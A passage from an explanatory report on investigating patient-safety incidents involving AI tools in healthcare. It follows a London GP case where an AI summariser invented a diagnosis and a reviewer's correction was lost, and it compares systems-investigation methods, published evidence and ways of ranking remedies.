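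Mui and colleagues also say that intake should record the action taken, but the form has no separate field for it. This is a serious gap for an approved AI error, because someone could describe the false summary in detail on the London form without mentioning that somebody had started to correct it.

Investigators may add the model version, logs and other technical details, but the review can go ahead without them. If the logs are missing, the group records this as a limitation and, where relevant, as a weakness the institution needs to fix. That rule would have helped in London, where Anima did not answer Nolan's questions.

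The group then traces where the risk entered and how it spread, from the patient's situation and the input to the output, the screen, the user's interpretation and the resulting action. Mui and colleagues call this "tool-in-loop attribution", which is meant to avoid choosing between blaming the AI and blaming the clinician. Finally, the group gives the case four labels. The table shows them for one of the paper's examples and, tentatively, for London.

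| Label | Methotrexate refill | London case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: what exposed the weakness | An incomplete medication history, and a pill bottle with daily dosing | Unknown, perhaps a template or the wrong document |
| Mechanism: how the risk arose | The AI trusted the bottle and missed the danger of taking a weekly drug daily. | Annie produced a false summary, and the correction did not reach the record. |
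| Clinical pathway: how it affected care | A recommendation that could cause severe harm if a clinician accepted it | A false diagnosis in the record, and presumably a screening invitation |
| Corrective action | An automatic check of the dosing frequency, and pharmacist review of high-risk refills | Check diagnoses against the letter, and show staff what they have saved. |

The group needs to record two mechanisms for the London case, the false summary and the lost correction. If it recorded only the false summary, a hospital searching its old cases for lost corrections would not find this one.

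Mui and colleagues tested the labels on five illustrative medication cases. Two clinicians applied the four labels to each case and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is a weak test, partly because none of the cases was a real incident. The raters' initials, SB and PM, also match those of two of the paper's authors, Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui, who would probably understand the labels in the same way. Perfect agreement on 20 independent judgements would still be compatible with a true agreement rate of about 83%, and judgements about the same case are probably not independent.

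The published classifications also concern bad advice from an AI and the harm it might cause, not how a reviewer came to approve that advice. The test therefore provides little evidence about the hardest part of the framework, which is working out how the tool, the user and the workflow together contributed to a failure. Mui and colleagues call for prospective studies across different institutions and AI systems.

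### From model failure to system harm

Sebin and Karaman Sebin published a related framework in September 2026 that follows a risk through five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the AI's behaviour, the response of people and workflows, the effect on care, and harm. An AI Morbidity and Mortality group usually starts with one event and reconstructs how it happened. The framework can also guide monitoring before anyone reports an event, because each stage has indicators, accountable people and criteria for action.

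At the human stage, for instance, an organisation would track how often staff accept wrong advice and how long they spend verifying outputs. If reliance on the AI looked unsafe, those responsible for the workflow could redesign it, clarify roles or restrict the tool. At the next stage, the organisation would look for changes in referrals, treatment and waiting times. Sebin and Karaman Sebin say each organisation should set its own numerical thresholds in advance to suit its circumstances.

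Separating the stages keeps people from treating every bad output as an injury. Researchers found actively harmful AI recommendations in Kenyan clinics, some of which reached the final documentation. In a later trial with 9,691 patients, treatment failure within 14 days did not differ significantly between the trial groups, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the intervention. An organisation needs to measure outputs, decisions and outcomes separately, because these trial results do not show that the recommendations were harmless.

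In the London case, the pathway would run from an unknown problem with the source document or the model, through the false summary and the failed correction, to the false entry and presumably the invitation. The nurse's question may then have prevented a worse outcome. CAST explains the failed correction in more detail, while the pathway is better for checking whether similar cases are becoming more common. The pathway's safeguards are still proposals, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe them as testable rather than as a validated safety standard.

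### Cost, training and responsibility

Systems methods take more work than a chain of five questions. Wong and Pawlicki report that healthcare staff have found AcciMap fairly intuitive but time-consuming. Vincent and colleagues think organisations could investigate fewer incidents in more depth, since many hospitals now produce repetitive reports that change little. A team can also use the London Protocol's main ideas in a discussion of five or ten minutes. With AI tools, practices could share the work, because one good investigation of a save screen would be useful to every practice that has it.

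A shortage of trained investigators is harder to solve. Many healthcare staff do not know the concepts CAST uses and can find the control structure difficult to draw. Vincent and colleagues want investigators to have a clinical or safety role and ideally some knowledge of human factors, the study of how people interact with their work and equipment. They say even observing a workplace properly takes training. A small general practice may have nobody with this background, and an untrained partner could easily fill a SEIPS table with guesses. The practice could still preserve the evidence, complete a simple intake form and ask for help from a patient safety specialist at its integrated care board, the NHS body that plans local services.

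Long lists of factors are also a problem. Vincent and colleagues warn that a large organisation can end up with hundreds of recommendations a year, far too many to carry out or monitor. They advise listing the factors fully at first, then choosing the few changes most likely to improve safety. They also advise against substantial organisational changes after a single incident. The London practice, for example, could check straight away whether Anima's code warning was on, but would need more evidence before reorganising how it handles all its letters. SEIPS and AcciMap do not rank the factors, so the team has to judge which matter most.

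If everyone shares responsibility, nobody may act. Vincent and colleagues therefore want every action to have a named person or team, a deadline, the necessary resources and a way to monitor its effect. Mui and colleagues also require an accountable owner and a follow-up plan. In the London case, the practice manager could be responsible for the code warning, and a named person at Anima could be responsible for showing staff which version they had filed.

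The practice can assign the first job itself but has to ask its supplier, Anima, to do the second, and a better diagram will not change that. It should therefore set a date for Anima's answer and decide in advance what to do if none comes. For example, it could have a clinician confirm every new long-term diagnosis from Annie, or stop using Annie's summaries.

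## Whether systems methods produce better findings and remedies

Systems methods should lead investigators to causes beyond the person nearest the incident, and to remedies that depend less on everyone being careful. Only a few studies have checked this against real investigation reports, and they cover patient safety incidents in general, not AI incidents. They can show the kinds of causes and remedies healthcare organisations usually settle on, but not how often investigators find a fault in an AI tool or get a supplier to fix it.

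### Eight problems with root cause analysis

Peerally and colleagues illustrate their critique of RCA with a real case. A patient at a large hospital received the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. Staff noticed soon afterwards and safely redid the operation. The investigators found that an assistant and the surgeon had each brought a lens into the operating room, and that a double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. It also introduced training, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, which the surgeon had chosen.

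The investigators had identified the second lens in the room as a cause, one that did not depend on anyone's diligence. But none of the remedies that Peerally and colleagues list would have kept that lens out of the room. So a team can find a useful cause and still choose a remedy that does not address it.

The table lists the eight problems that Peerally and colleagues see in RCA. They did not test an alternative, so the last column is a judgement about whether a systems method would help.

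| Problem | What tends to happen | Would a systems method help? |
|---|---|---|
| The search for one root cause | A simple story replaces several interacting causes. | Yes |
| Uneven quality | Local teams lack specialist skills. | No, because these methods need more skill. |
| Political influence | Teams leave out causes that their organisation would rather not address. | Partly, if they have to look for causes at every level |
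| Poor remedies | Teams prefer reminders to redesign, and organisations carry out only 45% to 70% of the planned actions. | Perhaps |
| Poor feedback | Staff who could face the next incident do not hear about the last one. | Not by itself |
| Isolated analysis | Each organisation studies its own incident, and similar ones happen elsewhere. | Only if organisations pool their findings |
| Confusion about blame | Staff hear "no blame" but can still face disciplinary or legal action. | Partly |
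| Many hands | Suppliers and others contribute, but the care organisation takes on problems it cannot fix. | It can identify suppliers but cannot make them act. |

A new method alone would solve only the first problem. A team using AcciMap can be as short of time as one using the five whys, and its managers can be just as reluctant to criticise a tool they bought.

### What 300 Australian reports contain

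*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 300 reports on the most serious incidents of 2022 and 2023. The reports came from 56 health services in three Australian states. Almost every team said it had taken a systems approach, but 39% had used RCA or its revised version, RCA2, and 16% had used the London Protocol. Only four teams (1%) had used AcciMap.

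The researchers used a mixture of SEIPS and AcciMap to classify each contributory factor at one or more levels of the system. For example, if a London report said that the summariser saved the original because both versions were still on the screen, they would probably have classified this factor under both people and tools. They gave the 923 factors 1,458 classifications, of which 677 (47%) concerned people.

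People featured in 73% of the factors, not 47%, if no factor was counted twice at the same level, and often together with something else. The category covers communication within teams and the patient's own condition as well as staff mistakes. A clearer sign of narrow thinking is that 32 reports (11%) named only factors to do with people.

Another 23% of reports listed no contributory factors at all. If anything, this figure understates the problem, because the count of factors also included "lessons learnt", influences that the investigators thought had not directly contributed to the incident. The median report listed two factors. By comparison, Bowditch and colleagues cite research in which human factors experts often found 15 or 16 in an aviation incident.

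Only 2% of classifications concerned the external environment. This may be the most worrying figure for AI incidents, because a supplier's decision about how to test its software would probably belong in that category. The decision could also count under tools and technology, which had 23%, but most of those classifications concerned local protocols and job aids. Investigators who seldom look outside their own organisation are unlikely to discover why Annie had no check for an invented hospital.

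The researchers also rated the recommendations, and again one recommendation could receive several ratings. Of these ratings, 43% were weak, 51% medium and 6% strong. One report in five contained at least one strong recommendation.

These figures depend on judgement because a single researcher classified the factors and recommendations in each report. The team discussed unclear cases every week but published measures of agreement only for the type of incident. The study also did not compare the methods with one another, and four AcciMap reports would be too few for that. The study shows that teams can say they use a systems approach without looking far into the system, but not what happens when they use one well.

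### Old and new reports in one English trust

A smaller study, *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), did compare the two approaches, using reports from a mental health trust in England before and after it adopted PSIRF. It included all seven comprehensive systems-based reports from the year to January 2025 and seven RCA reports chosen at random from the 28 that the trust completed in the year to January 2023.

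They scored each report from 0 (little evidence) to 2 (good evidence) on eight criteria. The table shows the average scores for five of these criteria. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two kinds of report did not really differ.

| Criterion | RCA reports | Systems reports | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involves the people affected | 0.86 | 2.00 | below 0.001 |
| Uses a systems approach | 1.14 | 2.00 | below 0.001 |
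| Makes systems-focused recommendations based on evidence | 1.00 | 1.86 | 0.027 |
| Avoids the language of blame | 0.86 | 1.57 | 0.096 |
| Treats human error as a symptom of a system problem | 0.86 | 1.43 | 0.174 |

The large improvement in involving patients, families and staff is valuable even if it doesn't improve the analysis. The last criterion probably matters most when a reviewer has approved an AI error, because a team that treats the reviewer's mistake as a symptom will go on to examine the software and the workload. The newer reports also scored higher on this criterion, but the difference was not statistically significant.

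With only seven reports in each group, that result is weak evidence either way. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement, calculated from the published averages and their spread, is roughly −0.3 to 1.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 2. The new approach could have had anything from no effect to a very large one on how the trust's investigators treated human error.

The two groups also covered different incidents. All seven systems reports concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths, whereas the RCA reports included a medication error and a case of aggression. The scoring tool was designed for systems-based reports, so RCA reports were likely to score lower even if they were good examples of their kind.

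The remedies changed less than the scores. Challinor and colleagues sorted them into three tiers: removing the hazard, designing a barrier against it, and using administrative controls such as training and policies. Administrative controls made up 82% of the remedies in the RCA reports and 89% in the systems reports, a difference that chance could easily explain. In both groups, the most common remedy was reminding staff of a policy or an expected standard.

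The systems reports did contain far more remedies, 136 compared with 57. They therefore had more in the top two tiers, 15 compared with 10, even though these were a smaller share of the total. Whether that is progress depends on what the trust did with them. If managers carry out the easiest remedies first, a long list could leave the better ones undone.

The two studies used different scales, so the 89% here and the 43% in Australia do not show that English remedies are weaker. For instance, Bowditch and colleagues rated a review of an existing policy as medium, while Challinor and colleagues put it in the lowest tier.

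It is also unclear how well results from mental health care apply to software. Challinor and colleagues point out that physical and design barriers suit stable hazards and standardised tasks better than the care of someone at risk of suicide. Saving a corrected document is a standardised task, so strong remedies for the London error should be easier to design, but they may be harder to obtain because only the supplier can build them.

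### Learning the language of systems

HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, published in October 2025, helps explain why remedies have changed so little. The 18 people interviewed for it were all HSSIB investigators and educators, who train NHS staff and read their reports, so its account of what NHS staff think is second-hand.

According to the interviewees, staff welcomed the move away from blaming individuals. Most now knew the term SEIPS and often mentioned it in reports, but many used it superficially. They sorted findings into the six elements as if these were separate "buckets", without examining how the elements affected one another. A London report written this way would list the distraction and the two saved versions under different elements without connecting them.

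Limited training is one reason. By July 2025, 21,952 NHS staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course in systems investigation and 6,598 (30%) had completed it, though some of the others were presumably still working through it. Most of those who attended the course's support sessions had no other training in these methods, and the course was never meant to prepare people to use them unaided. HSSIB has since developed a course in which staff practise using SEIPS under supervision.

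HSSIB also found that many staff use the scoring tool from the Challinor study as a checklist when they write reports. This is sensible, but it makes high scores harder to interpret. If the trust's investigators used it this way, their reports may have improved partly because they knew what a reader would look for.

*Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* (Challinor, Berzins and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 professionals at two English mental health trusts that had recently started using PSIRF. All of them considered systems-based investigations more robust, and none preferred RCA. Some worried that the new approach could overlook poor practice by an individual. Others thought that blame had moved from front-line staff to middle managers. In the London case, it might move to the practice manager, who has no more control over Anima's save screen than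 the summariser does.

### Ranking the London remedies

Recommendation strength rates how far a remedy works without relying on people to behave differently. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed a scale for this in 2001, based on one that other industries had long used to protect workers. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guide, *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, reproduces the scale with examples. The table applies the scale to the London case, using "medium" for the guide's "intermediate".

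| Strength | Remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Remind or retrain staff to check which version they are saving. | A busy summariser forgets. |
| Weak | Have a colleague look over each approved summary. | The colleague assumes the first check was good. |
| Medium | Have two people list the diagnoses in the letter independently, then compare their lists with the summary. | It takes so long that the practice gives it up. |
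| Medium | Provide a quiet room for reviewing. | The summariser saves the wrong version without being distracted. |
| Medium | Show an alert when someone is about to file a version without their corrections. | Staff get used to dismissing alerts. |
| Strong | Make the software refuse a summary if the source hospital is not on an official register. | A false summary names a real hospital. |
| Strong | Make the software discard the uncorrected version once editing begins. | The reviewer notices nothing and never starts editing. |

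IHI rates a double check, where one person reviews another's calculation, as a weak safeguard. The rating rises to medium if two nurses each calculate the dose independently. A second summariser who sees a finished summary with a colleague's name on it is doing the weaker kind of check.

Either of the strong remedies would probably have kept the false summary out of the London patient's record. The register check would have rejected "Health Hospital" before anyone had to correct the summary. But it would also reject genuine letters from a private clinic or a hospital abroad unless the practice could add those providers to the list. If genuine letters were rejected every day, staff would soon look for a way round the check.

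The software should keep a copy of the discarded original in its log, since investigators may later need to find out what the AI wrote, but it should make the copy impossible to file. A reviewer who deletes a correct diagnosis by mistake should also be able to use the copy to restore it.

IHI says that every review should produce at least one strong or medium action. Weak actions are often necessary and can serve as temporary measures, but are unlikely to be enough on their own. The London practice could remind its summarisers about the save screen on the day it discovered the error, provide a quiet room that week, and ask Anima to change the software.

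Each action should also have a measure of whether it worked. For example, after a software change, the practice could start correcting 50 test summaries, interrupt each correction and then try to save. The change has failed if the software files any of the original versions.

### When a strong remedy prevents fewer errors

A remedy rated strong does not necessarily prevent more errors than one rated medium, because the rating does not account for how many errors the remedy could affect. In the invented example of 20 wrong summaries a week, the reviewer who catches 80% each year misses about 208 and loses about eight corrections when saving them.

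Software that always keeps the correction would prevent those eight. A quiet room that raised the catch rate from 80% to 85% would prevent 52. The software change is still worth making because it would work even on the busiest day and take none of the reviewer's time. But an organisation that made only this change would still file about 200 wrong summaries a year.

Research has not established how well the ratings predict results. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 studies of hospital investigations and found very little evidence behind such scales. None of the studies fully reported whether the incidents recurred. In one, similar incidents recurred despite several investigations. In another, local managers rated 84% of the actions they had carried out as making things "better" or "much better", but they may have been judging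 their own work.

Counting repeat incidents would not settle the question either, because hospitals detect only a minority of incidents. This is a particular problem with AI summaries, where a practice that stopped looking for false diagnoses would report fewer of them.

The reasoning behind the scale is still persuasive. People forget reminders, and new staff will have missed last year's training, whereas a barrier in the software works for everyone. Using the scale to compare remedies for the same failure is reasonable. To choose between remedies for different failures, an organisation also needs to know how common each failure is.

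### Why investigators choose weak remedies

Lea and colleagues counted 4,579 recommendations in the studies they reviewed. Of these, 1,257 (27%) were for training and only 16 (0.3%) were for forcing functions, such as a barrier that stops someone from filing the wrong version. Hospitals in several countries showed the same preference, so one health system's habits are unlikely to explain it.

One reason is that investigators have little help turning findings into recommendations. None of the 11 studies described a specific method for doing so. A team may spend weeks interviewing staff and drawing diagrams, then have to think of remedies in the last meeting before the deadline. Training is an easy choice because it is familiar and nobody is likely to oppose it.

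Investigators also adapt their recommendations to what their organisations will accept. Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, interviewed and surveyed health service staff in Australia and a few international experts. Participants described a "learned powerlessness" about changing the wider system, which led them to propose weaker recommendations that needed fewer resources. In the survey, 95% agreed that investigations were a valuable use of resources, but only 45% agreed that the recommendations were achievable.

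HSSIB heard something similar in England, where some staff said they had to limit their reports to problems that their organisation could fix internally and quickly. One person interviewed by Challinor and colleagues said executives pushed back against wide-ranging recommendations when they would have preferred supervision for an individual nurse. Even in an investigation that used SEIPS, this pressure would encourage investigators to attribute an approved AI error to the reviewer, because retraining a reviewer is internal and quick.

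Outcome bias can affect remedies as well. In an experiment for his doctoral thesis, *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, Lea (2025) found that when the patient in a scenario came to greater harm, people were more likely to choose punitive recommendations and thought it more important to investigate. Expertise in patient safety reduced the effect of the outcome but did not remove it.

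Time and money limit what investigators can do even when managers are sympathetic. NHS England introduced PSIRF without central funding, and HSSIB reports that some staff trained or completed investigations in their own time. Some organisations set up dedicated safety teams, while others gave the work to clinicians who already had full workloads. A clinician with a few spare hours can write a reminder but is unlikely to test a save screen, negotiate with a supplier and return months later to see whether the change worked.

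Changing what suppliers do is the hardest problem. Peerally and colleagues note that care organisations usually lack the legal mandate, resources and authority to do it. The London practice controls only one very strong remedy, which is to stop using Annie's summaries. That would remove the hazard completely, but staff would then have to process every letter by hand and would make some mistakes of their own.

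IHI advises teams to recommend the most effective actions they can think of, without censoring themselves, and to let senior managers decide whether to accept the cost. Managers who reject an action should record the reason so that the team can look for another way to address the problem. A practice could treat its supplier similarly, by asking for the change in writing and recording the answer. The report would then list the reviewer's retraining alongside any stronger remedy that managers or the supplier had refused.

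Several practices asking together would have a better chance. Peerally and colleagues suggest that organisations pool their incidents, because the need to redesign a product may become clear only when the same problem appears in many places. If 20 practices reported that corrections sometimes disappeared, Anima would struggle to blame it on one distracted summariser. But nobody reliably brings such reports together. HSSIB found that investigations across several organisations rarely happen, and that the integrated care boards that are supposed to coordinate them often lack the staff or skills. When HSSIB wrote its report, the government had told the boards to halve their running costs.
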